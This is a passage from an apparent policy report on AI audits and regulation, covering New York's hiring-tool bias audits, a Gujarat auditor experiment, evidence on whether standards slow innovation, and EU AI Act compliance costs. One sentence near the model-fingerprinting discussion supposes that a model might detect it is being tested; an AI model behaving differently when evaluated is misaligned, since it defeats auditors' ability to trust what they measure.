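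The EU's later medical-device rules require notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples. An AI certifier could miss a similar substitution if it examined documents about one model while customers used another. This can happen without dishonesty if the developer updates the model the week after the audit.

### Compulsory audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best evidence so far of what happens when a government requires a numerical AI audit. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion has had to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor reports impact ratios, which compare selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

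Many tools give applicants a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide a large difference at the top of the ranking. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and 540 from group A and 460 from group B score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 60 of them come from group A and 40 from group B, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.67.

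The law sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.30 has complied with it, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The law was meant to let applicants avoid employers with bad results and to push employers towards fairer tools through publicity. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules also do not settle how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they should collect or how to interpret it. The employer commissions the audit, but it usually rents the tool from a vendor that holds the training data and the model, so even a diligent auditor may see little of either.

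For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers about five months after the law took effect and searched for the audit reports and notices of 391 employers. They found audit reports for 18 employers (about 5%) and notices for 13 (about 3%).

The study could not show that the 95% of employers with no audit on their websites had broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have seen the results and decided not to publish them.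 Outsiders cannot tell whether such an employer is breaking the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Employers also had a financial reason to stay silent. Publishing a poor ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case, which could cost far more than the penalty. The penalty is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

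In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the reports they studied were above 0.8. This may be because most hiring tools treat groups similarly, but employers with bad results also had the most to gain from not publishing, so the published results are hard to trust as a picture of the market.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, although much of it may fall outside the law. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to tell whether a tool is improving.

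They also found that missing data could change many of the results. For example, suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men, 450 of 1,000 women, and 100 of 500 applicants whose sex the employer did not record. An audit can leave out the last group and report a ratio of 0.90 between women's and men's selection rates. But if all 500 were women, the true selection rate for women would be about 37% and the ratio would be 0.73.

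### Who checked the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. Its then commissioner told the city council in June 2025 that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said the agency had received few complaints.

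The state comptroller, New York's public auditor, published a review of the agency's work that December and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the main findings. The agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the agency, so the low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

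The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It has since gained more money, more staff, a research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement and lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's early priorities. The Chief reports in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated tools affect employees. These changes address weaknesses, but the bias audit still has no pass mark.

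### Changing who pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit no longer choose and pay them. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. On paper, audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for only three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

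Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial with 473 factories. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000, which was often too little to cover the required measurements.
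- They sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke. When engineers repeated the measurements, 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings (73%) were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all the pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

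The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest factories. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the higher fee or the repeat measurements. Some false reporting also continued. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries, and Gujarat's regulator imposed unusually severe penalties. In the year before the trial, it cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten, so owners had good reason to act when auditors started telling the truth.

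### What would make AI checks more reliable

Like Gujarat's old safeguards, ISO/IEC 42006 regulates auditors' qualifications and conduct but lets the client choose and pay them. AI certifiers may well be more honest than Gujarat's auditors were, and accreditation adds supervision. But nobody has published a comparable experiment on AI audits, so buyers have little evidence of how honest AI certifiers are.

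The Gujarat results are also the best reason to think that weak checks can improve. New York could collect a fee from employers, assign auditors at random, pay them from the fund, and have a second auditor repeat some of the work. If the city rechecked a random 20% of audits, an auditor who falsified ten would have an 89% chance of at least one being rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Repeating a bias calculation from the same records would be much cheaper than sending engineers back to a factory.

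Null compliance needs a different remedy. The city could require every large employer to state in a public register whether it uses a hiring tool and, if it thinks the tool falls outside the law, why, so that filing nothing would itself break the law. The EU database should partly serve the same purpose, because developers have to register most of the listed high-risk systems. The Act lets developers decide that some tools in listed areas are not high-risk, for example because they perform only a narrow task, but this exemption does not cover tools that profile people, as most CV-ranking software does.

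An auditor could catch a substitution like PIP's by recording a digital fingerprint of the model it tested and comparing it with the fingerprint of the model in use. It could also buy access as an ordinary customer and test the live service without warning. Such checks are easier for software than for implants, but the developer would have to let someone check the fingerprint, and a model might still detect that it was being tested.

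Repeat testing exposes a bad auditor only if good auditors would reach the same result. The Gujarat engineers measured the same pollutants as the auditors, using the same methods and legal limits, so a large and consistent gap was strong evidence of false reporting. For a CV tool, a standard would first have to specify the metric and how to handle missing data, because honest auditors can differ on both.

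Random assignment would also be hard to use for the most advanced models, because few organisations have the skills to test them and some of those already work closely with developers. A government could instead choose the evaluator from a short list, pay it through a levy on developers and give it a legal right to see the model and publish what it finds.

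## Did standards and safety rules slow innovation in other industries?

Levies, audits and tests all make it more expensive to bring an AI system to market, and some useful systems may never appear as a result. Evidence from older industries suggests this can happen. In the United States, the first medical device of a given kind waited longer for approval than later ones, and the number of new phone apps roughly halved around the time an EU privacy law took effect. But published guidelines seem to have shortened the wait for devices, and formal standards were associated with more efficient innovation among German firms in uncertain markets. Most studies of innovation don't measure the harm a rule prevents, so even when they find that a rule slowed innovation, they can't show whether its benefits outweighed that loss.

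### How rules slow development and how they speed it up

Rules have a chilling effect when their cost or uncertainty leads companies to drop useful development, delay it or move it elsewhere. Cost matters most to small companies, because much of it is the same whatever a company's size. If documenting and testing a CV-screening tool costs £200,000 (an invented figure), a start-up with yearly sales of £1 million spends 20% of its revenue on this, while a company with yearly sales of £1 billion spends 0.02%.

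Waiting for approval is also expensive because the company pays for its capital while the product earns nothing. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* points out that a patent's term runs from the filing date, so a longer assessment leaves fewer years of protected sales.

Uncertainty about a rule can stop a project even if the rule itself would have cost little to follow. The National Academies' *Abstract of "The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States"* distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Policy uncertainty arises when a company expects a rule that does not exist yet, as British AI developers have done since ministers promised binding rules. Compliance uncertainty arises when the rule exists but the company can't tell whether its product meets it, as with the EU's "appropriate level of accuracy". According to Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds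 back innovation*, a company can rationally delay an investment it could not reverse, and the effect is strongest among smaller firms.

Standards can also lock an industry into old methods. For example, software that keeps learning may be unable to pass a test written for software that never changes after release.

The same standards can also speed up development. Foucart and Li, in *Role of Technology Standards in Product Innovation*, cite research on how standards can restrict the variety of technology but also give companies a written source of good practice. Without one, a start-up could get that knowledge only by hiring people who had learned it elsewhere. Standards also make products compatible. Hospital scanners store images in a shared format called DICOM, so a company that makes X-ray software doesn't have to write a different version for each make of scanner. A certificate that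 buyers trust helps a good product from an unknown company compete with a famous brand.

Clear rules can replace vague duties that make companies overcautious. In *Stuck in translation*, interviewees discussing digital health complained that relevant regulation was missing and that existing regulation was too complex. Some drug companies had slowed digital projects because their compliance staff did not know what the law required.

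Timing may explain why studies of standards disagree. *Impact of Industry Conditions on Innovation* notes that standardising too early or too late can do harm, and that researchers often don't specify which phase of a technology's life they are studying.

### Waiting for a device to be approved

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve high-risk medical devices, such as heart valves, before companies can sell them. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology*, studied how long approval took for 847 devices submitted between 1977 and 2007. The FDA sorts devices into 249 narrow categories by design and function, so Stern could compare the first device in a category with later ones.

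Approval took 7.2 months longer on average for the first device of its kind than for the next one submitted after its approval. Stern reports the difference as 34% by reading a logarithmic result directly as a percentage, but an exact conversion gives about 40%. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the journal version of the study, repeats the 34% and the 7.2 months. For new drugs, by contrast, approval was slightly faster for the first entrants. The FDA has regulated drugs for much longer than devices and has well-defined requirements for testing them.

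Stern estimated the cost of the delay using a survey that put the average cost of bringing a high-risk device to market at $94 million, and assumed that capital costs 11.5% a year. A delay of 7.2 months, or 0.6 of a year, raises the $94 million by a fraction of e^(0.115 × 0.6) − 1, or about 7%, which is $6.7 million.

Stern used heart devices to test whether the first device in a category waits longer because the FDA needs time to understand a new technology. A new design can put a familiar technology into a new category. The FDA first approved an implanted defibrillator in 1984, for example, but later created new categories for different designs. The first device in a category waited five to seven months longer even after Stern accounted for whether the FDA had already approved something with the same function. Being the first device with that function made no detectable difference, but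 this result is weak because its margin of error was about 11 months in either direction.

Companies also needed to know what evidence to submit and in what form. Stern studied four sets of guidelines that the FDA published after it had approved several devices of each kind.

| Device | Guidelines published | Average wait before | Average wait after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | March 2008 | 15.4 months | 8.8 months |
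| Catheter ablation devices | August 2008 | 14.3 months | 9.4 months |
| Heart valves | January 2010 | 11.8 months | 9.0 months |
| Other stents for blood vessels | April 2010 | 13.5 months | 8.0 months |

The FDA might have written guidelines for types of device whose approvals were already getting faster, so Stern compared these devices with similar ones that had no guidelines. Stern estimated that the guidelines cut the wait for approval by 6.1 months, or 41%.

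This is encouraging, but only 15 of the 64 applications came after the guidelines. The fall may also look larger than it was. Stern ended the main sample in 2007 because later data would include only applications the FDA had approved quickly. All the applications made under the guidelines came after 2007, so some slow ones may be missing.

Financially constrained companies made up 7% to 17% of first entrants in heart devices and 14% to 23% of followers, depending on the definition. This fits the idea that small firms avoid going first, although the difference was statistically weak. The study can't show how many companies gave up, because it covers only FDA-approved devices.

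*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) comes closer to measuring lost innovation by studying cases where the FDA loosened its rules for some types of medical device but not others. The number and quality of new technologies rose in the types with looser rules, relative to the others, especially among small and inexperienced firms.

### Apps that left and apps that never arrived

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and restricted how app developers and other companies could use personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps a quarter had been leaving the store, but around 600,000 left in the quarter when the law took effect. The number of new apps then fell by 47%.

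The apps that left were mostly unpopular, accounting for about 3% of total use. The missing new apps could matter more, because developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed. If they could predict success perfectly, higher costs would stop only the failures. If they could not predict it at all, a 47% drop in new apps would mean 47% fewer successful ones. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, which is much closer to the second case.

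Janßen and colleagues used a market model to estimate that consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, falls by 32% in the long run. This is a projection for when every app in the store dates from the years of lower entry, not an observed loss. The estimated loss is 17.5% if developers have a slight ability to predict success, as the installation figures suggest. It would be about 13% if users found it much easier to replace one app with another than the model assumes.

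Kollnig and Binns (2022) argue in response that Google caused many of the exits by clearing out old and low-quality apps. Google's store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in March 2018, two months before the law took effect, which looks more like one decision by Google than thousands of decisions by developers. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the number of apps in its store did not drop in the same way.

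Some of the evidence that Janßen and colleagues use to blame the GDPR for apps leaving the market would fit removals by Google just as well. Apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter (30% against 16%), but Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy. The apps that left had received fewer updates, as we would expect if Google was removing neglected apps.

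The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because the number arriving in Apple's store also fell by about half. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. But researchers cannot compare the EU with an unaffected region, because the GDPR covers any company that handles EU residents' data. Apps from Japan, India and four other countries outside the EU left at about the same rate as EU apps. The fall in new apps also began before the GDPR took effect. Developers may have been preparing for the law, or the market may have been slowing down for other reasons.

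Janßen and colleagues also compare the loss, which they put at about $29 per user a year, with the gain in privacy. They use earlier research to value the reduction in apps' requests for sensitive data at $1 to $11. With the 17.5% estimate, the loss would be about $16, much closer to the top of that range. The range leaves out other benefits of the GDPR, such as better security and the right to have data deleted. The researchers have little confidence in their dollar figures, and they decline to judge the law as a whole from these results.

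### Staying below 50 employees

French labour law allows a cleaner comparison, although it is not a safety rule. A company takes on many more duties when it reaches 50 employees, including setting up a council to represent its staff. A firm with 49 employees therefore has a reason to avoid an invention that would make it grow a little.

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) found that firms just below the regulatory threshold were less likely to innovate, and that they increased their innovation less than other firms when demand for their products rose. According to ITIF (2021), a US technology think tank, an earlier draft used data on more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007 and measured innovation by patent applications.

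In the 2021 version of the paper, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by about 5.4%, which lowered welfare by the equivalent of 2.2% of consumption. The evidence near the threshold is strong because firms with 45 and 49 employees are otherwise much alike. The national figures are less certain because they depend on a model that extends the result to firms of every size.

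The rules reduced only incremental innovation, meaning improvements to existing technology. According to the Cato Institute's summary of the research, a firm willing to pay the cost of crossing the threshold will aim for an invention big enough to take it well beyond 50 employees. Brookings cites evidence of the opposite under the GDPR, where companies moved from radical to incremental innovation. A rule can therefore change the kind of innovation as well as the amount, and which kind it favors seems to depend on the rule.

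Patents are also an incomplete measure of innovation, because companies improve a lot of software without patenting the changes. The study does not count what employees gained from better representation and other protections, so it can't show that France would be better off without them.

### Harm prevented and effort redirected

Stern does not try to settle whether faster approval would be worth any loss of safety. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* tries to weigh the two by comparing medical devices in the EU and the United States, where testing requirements were stricter. The comparison suggests that the extra testing gave buyers useful information about quality. In the study's model, US policy was close to the best balance between the value of that information and the losses from delay, while the EU could have gained from more testing. A rule can therefore delay some products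 and still leave people better off overall.

Faster approval may carry risks that a count of new products doesn't measure. WHYY's *U.S. goal to be 'first' on devices worries former regulators* reports an Associated Press investigation of the FDA's device division. Annual approvals of new devices more than tripled under one director, while warning letters to manufacturers fell by about 80%. Critics said companies were winning approval with smaller and less rigorous studies. The devices on sale included spinal rods that can leave metal shards in children. These figures do not prove that faster approval caused injuries, and the drop in warning letters could mean either that manufacturers improved or that the agency became more lenient.

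Rules can also redirect innovation. Companies may develop new ways to meet a rule, as carmakers did when governments limited exhaust emissions. ITIF (2011) calls this compliance innovation. If the rule is narrow, companies may instead invent something it doesn't cover. For example, a bank facing strict rules on cheques might develop electronic transfers.

Cost predictions can be badly wrong because they assume technology will stay the same. American industry warned that fitting power stations with scrubbers, which remove pollution from smoke, would bankrupt companies, but the scrubbers turned out to be inexpensive.

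*Regulation and Responsible Innovation* (2025) models a company that has to choose between developing its product and learning what harm the product might do. If a rule leads an AI developer to move ten engineers from new features to finding dangerous failures, a study that counts products or patents may record only a loss of innovation. Yet the safety work could be just as inventive, and people outside the company might benefit more from it.

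### Standards, regulation and uncertain markets

*The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets* (Blind, Petersen and Riillo, 2017) examines formal standards separately from government regulation. It uses German data from the Community Innovation Survey of European companies to study innovation efficiency, which is roughly how much innovation a firm gets for its effort.

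In markets with little uncertainty, formal standards were associated with lower efficiency and regulation with higher efficiency. In highly uncertain markets, the results were reversed.

Blind and colleagues' explanation is that when technology and demand are changing quickly, governments know less than the companies on standards committees and can easily write a rule that fits badly. In a settled market, governments can catch up, and the larger danger is that established companies will shape a standard to keep rivals out.

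The reversal is a reason not to treat standards and regulation as the same thing, but a survey like this can't show that either one caused the difference, because companies in regulated markets may differ from others in ways it does not record. Efficiency is also weak evidence of whether the resulting products were safe.

Some estimates of the benefits of standards are much larger. A 2015 report by the consultancy Cebr, commissioned by BSI, attributed about 37% of British productivity growth between 1921 and 2013 to standards. A 2005 UK government study put the share at about 13% for 1948 to 2002. The gap is a reason to doubt both figures, even though they cover different periods.

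Studies of this kind usually compare national productivity with the number of standards in force over many years. Both tend to rise in a growing economy, and a richer country can afford to write more standards, so it is hard to tell which causes which. A simple count also gives an obscure vocabulary standard the same weight as the standard for shipping containers. BSI sells standards, so it has an interest in a high estimate. Its figure may still be right, but it is not a sound basis for predicting how AI standards will affect growth. In a review for the British innovation foundation Nesta, Blind found few empirical studies of standards and innovation, and concluded that standards can help innovation under certain conditions, such as an open process for writing them.

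### What carries over to AI

X-ray software is a medical device, so the findings on approval apply to it fairly directly. A supplier that knows which images to test the software on, how many it needs and how to present the results should spend less time answering a regulator's questions. The same reasoning applies to CV-screening software that developers assess themselves, because they still have to decide what evidence is enough.

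AI changes much faster than stents. The FDA received its first application for a drug-eluting stent in 2002 and published guidelines in 2008, after approving four products. An AI guideline that took six years would describe models that most customers had stopped using. Guidance on what a report should contain will probably last longer than guidance on a particular test, since a regulator will always need to know what a developer tested and how uncertain the results are. *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, argues that guidance should give companies a genuine safe harbour without becoming compulsory in practice. This matters more in AI, where an approved method may be out of date within a year.

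General-purpose models are harder to compare with devices. A heart valve has one function, and the FDA can put it in a category with similar products. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and help screen job applicants, so no single set of trials covers all its uses. A model may also harm people who never chose to use it, such as victims of a cyberattack, and a study of the benefits to customers would leave them out.

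The findings about small firms have little relevance to the companies that train the most advanced models, which can afford lawyers and testing teams. The findings are more relevant to the thousands of smaller businesses that build products on those models. Like app developers, these businesses often can't tell in advance which product will succeed, so a cost that stops many of them from trying could prevent some valuable products as well as many poor ones.

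The German results seem to support using standards rather than detailed regulation for AI, because its market is so uncertain. But the EU's harmonised standards have features of both, since they are voluntary but have legal effects. The small number of leading AI developers also increases the risk that established companies will control a standard, even while the technology is still changing. It also makes the effects on those developers hard to measure. Stern could compare 847 devices, whereas a handful of companies release most of the leading AI models, and any rule is likely to affect all of them at about the same time.

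## What have AI rules and standards cost developers so far?

Nobody can yet measure what the EU's rules for high-risk AI cost developers, because those rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The direct evidence on AI consists of forecasts, interviews with companies preparing for the rules, and a few AI products that reached Europe late. It suggests that a small company without a quality system faces high compliance costs, and that delays in the standards have raised those costs. It does not show how many useful products the AI Act has stopped, if any.

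### What the Commission expected

Most of the cost figures cited come from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared with the draft AI Act in 2021. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, wrote it with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone.

The study takes an average AI system worth €170,000 and lists the tasks needed to meet five sets of requirements, on training data, records, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. The tasks take about 343 hours a year, which costs about €11,000 at €32 an hour. Security testing, extra data and a fifth of a full-time employee add €18,300. The total is €29,277 a year, or 17% of the system's value.

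Companies already do some of this work, and the study estimates that allowing for it would cut the cost from €29,277 to about €18,600 by 2025. However, most of the experts at a workshop held for the study thought its assumed wage of €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling the wage would raise the original estimate to about €53,000, or 31% of the system's value.

A quality management system costs much more. The study estimates that a company with 100 employees would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and get its first product assessed, and then €71,400 a year. If it already had a quality system, it would initially pay €117,750 to €174,800. These figures came from interviews with one specialist in health software at Philips, although six of the 11 people who gave written feedback at the workshop considered them the most realistic.

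The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* used far lower figures, such as €6,000 to €7,000 per application for meeting the main requirements. The Commission's internal quality-control board gave an early version a negative opinion. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left out the cost of a quality system because most companies making AI systems already had one. The X-ray company probably did, since it has to follow medical-device law, but a start-up that screens CVs may never have needed one.

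### The same duty in a small company and a large one

The study treats most of the cost as fixed. In the first year, a company without a quality system pays €167,000 to €236,000 whatever its size, plus an amount that rises with the number of employees. The table applies the study's formula to companies with 10 and 100 employees and assumes each employee brings in €100,000 a year. The formula only covers companies with up to 100 employees, so the last row assumes that a company 100 times larger would pay ten times as much.

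| Employees | Yearly revenue | First-year cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €1 million | €177,000–252,000 | 18–25% |
| 100 | €10 million | €264,000–401,000 | 2.6–4.0% |
| 10,000 | €1 billion | €2.6–4.0 million | 0.3–0.4% |

The fixed cost includes €62,400 a year for a full-time employee to maintain the quality system. At the smallest company, this employee would be a tenth of the staff.

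The study also assumes that outside auditors check the company and its product. The final Act lets the CV company assess itself. Without audit fees, the cost for a ten-person company falls to about €130,000 to €185,000. That is still 13% to 19% of its revenue, enough to make some founders choose a different product.

### How a think tank reached €31 billion

Mueller (2021) estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), whose funders include large technology companies.

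The €31 billion figure can be reproduced from the Commission's study by taking 17.2% of its higher forecast for AI investment in the EU, which totals €182 billion from 2021 to 2025. But the Act's main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed would be 10% of all systems. Counting only those reduces the cost to €3.1 billion, and excluding work that companies already do reduces it to €2.4 billion. Requiring an outside assessment of every high-risk system, which the final Act does not do, would raise it to €4.4 billion.

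CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) made both objections and called the €31 billion figure grossly exaggerated. It also criticised Mueller for treating whole sectors as high-risk. In education, for example, the draft Act covered AI that assesses students or decides who gets a place, but not every AI system in a school.

CEPS was right about the total, although its 10% high-risk share was an assumption. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) cites an industry survey of 113 AI companies that put the share at 33%. With that share, the study's method gives about €8 billion, a quarter of Mueller's figure.

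CEPS was less fair about another of Mueller's claims, that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS suggested that he had simply added the set-up cost to the yearly cost. But its own study also adds them, giving a first-year total of up to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees. Mueller wrongly applied this total to a smaller business, which Tech Monitor reports he defined as having up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. The study's figure for a company with 50 employees is €216,000 to €319,000.

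The article on ITIF's website also reports Mueller as saying that his figure took into account the cost of a quality system. That is true of the €400,000, but the €31 billion can be reached without that cost. The fall in investment has even less support, because the Commission's study estimates what companies would spend, not how investors would respond. Some companies told its researchers that they might avoid regulated AI altogether. Each company that did so would lower total spending on compliance, so the total could be low even if many products were lost.

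Others kept citing both of Mueller's numbers. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that €400,000 would take 40% of an average small or medium-sized company's profit, assuming a turnover of €10 million. Most such companies have a much smaller turnover. In March 2026, the €31 billion figure appeared in a headline again, in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* by Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), the head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE.

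### What 23 organisations expected

Interviews with companies show more clearly where the costs come from. Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 European organisations with 5 to 4,000 staff, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing.

Some companies expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, as well as 10% to 20% of their founders' or managers' time. One medical technology company put the cost of certification above €200,000, and legal technology companies expected to spend €200,000 to €300,000 a year. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work*, which summarizes the research, describes costs for small and medium-sized companies as "starting at approximately €200k annually", but €200,000 is the middle of the range, which starts at about €100,000.

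Most of the companies thought the original deadline of August 2026 was impractical. They estimated that adopting a single standard takes about 12 months, based on experience with standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. JTC 21 was planning about 35 documents, and the companies expected only six to eight months between publication and the deadline. The 12 months would not add up across all 35, since a company can work on several standards at once and some of the documents are vocabularies or rules for auditors. The postponement has solved the problem for quality management, because companies have more than 13 months between the citation of EN 18286 and the new deadline. It has not yet solved it for the standards that are still missing.

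Companies also didn't know what evidence would satisfy a regulator, especially on bias and robustness. One manufacturer could document how it had developed its system but was unsure which ways of validating its performance would be acceptable. Few of the organisations took part in writing the standards that might answer these questions. The smaller ones lacked time and knowledge, and several interviewees thought the process favoured large corporations.

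Companies' experience with other rules clearly affected what they expected from regulation. Established healthcare and legal technology companies thought it might increase customers' trust, and some medical companies were confident of meeting the deadline. Companies in education and other sectors with little previous regulation expected a harder time.

The researchers have their own interests in AI regulation. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems. Ebel also works for CertifAI, and Jäck works for the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of an investment firm. These interests partly conflict, since strict rules create customers for a testing company, while the association's members would benefit from lighter rules. The interviews are good evidence of the kinds of problems companies face, but weak evidence of the average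 cost, because the sample was not random and most of the costs were expected rather than already incurred.

### Later interviews and surveys

*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on a workshop and interviews with 15 companies and civil society organisations. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, paid for the study, and the German AI Association supported it. Some companies said they limited or avoided high-risk AI to reduce their legal burden, even when they lost business as a result. Others had to spend time reassuring customers who were afraid to use AI.

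Much of the criticism concerned duplicated work. The online bank N26 estimated an overlap of about 90% between the Act's conformity assessment and German banking rules it already follows. A medical software company wanted the body that already assesses its products to add the AI requirements to its checklist. These complaints are a good argument for accepting the same evidence under the Act and existing rules, but not for dropping the requirements.

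A smaller study, *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), surveyed 15 practitioners. Seven of them (47%) reported spending less than 10 hours a month on rules such as the AI Act and the GDPR. That is under 120 hours a year, about a third of the Commission study's estimate for a single system. Most of their organisations were still in the early stages of preparation, so the hours will probably rise.

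There is little evidence on whether AI rules have led companies to relocate. Some transport companies told Kilian and colleagues that they were considering markets with lighter rules, and healthcare companies found the United States a more attractive place to launch first. These are intentions and opinions. Neither interview study counted companies that had moved, investments that had fallen through or products that had disappeared.

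### The law, the standard and the wait

Companies usually give a single figure for compliance, which can combine three separate costs. One comes from the law itself, which requires the CV company to test its software for bias, keep records and arrange human oversight even if no standard exists.

Developers bear the cost of obtaining a standard, learning it and changing their procedures to fit it. The documents are a small part of this cost. Kilian and colleagues give a typical price of €100 to €300 per standard, so all 35 would cost €3,500 to €10,500, and companies can ask for free copies of those the Commission has cited. The larger risk is that developers will apply standards to systems the law doesn't cover. Kilian and colleagues expect developers of lower-risk AI to follow the high-risk standards too, to reassure customers and reduce their liability.

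The third cost arises when a standard isn't ready in time. The CV company then has to pay lawyers and technical experts to defend its own interpretation of the law, and may have to redo the work later. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that a lack of mature standards could make compliance expensive and enforcement inconsistent.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the CV company spends €100,000 a year on what the law requires. It would spend another €20,000 a year following a finished standard, or another €60,000 on expert advice and repeated work without one. A survey taken before the standard is ready would therefore find a cost of €160,000. Finishing the standard would save the company €40,000 a year, while abandoning it would save nothing. Kilian and colleagues did their interviews when most of the standards were unfinished, so some of the frustration they recorded was probably about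 the wait.

### Products that reached Europe late

Delayed launches seem to be the clearest evidence of lost innovation, because people elsewhere can already use the product. But the best-known delays in Europe came mainly from privacy and competition law.

| Product | Delay | Main law involved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 | Privacy |
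| Google's Bard | Launched in the EU in July 2023, about two months after its wide release elsewhere | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence | Reached iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, about five months after the United States | Competition |
| Meta's multimodal Llama model | Withheld from the EU in 2024 | Mainly privacy |

*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) cites Meta's decision as an example of regulatory uncertainty in a policy environment shaped by the AI Act. But Meta's main complaint at the time was about using Europeans' data for training. A month earlier, the Irish privacy regulator had asked Meta to delay training its models on Facebook and Instagram posts.

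Apple blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to let competitors' products work with their own. Apple argued that this requirement could weaken users' privacy and security. It was also disputing the law with the Commission, so its explanation may have been partly a negotiating position.

All four decisions came before the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first duties did not apply until February 2025. Companies may have held back partly because they expected strict rules, but they cannot have been struggling to comply with the Act yet. The delays also had some benefits. For example, OpenAI added an age check and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training before ChatGPT returned to Italy.

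These cases involve some of the world's richest companies, whose decisions make the news. But a start-up that drops a hiring tool because of the AI Act will rarely announce it.

### The argument over delay

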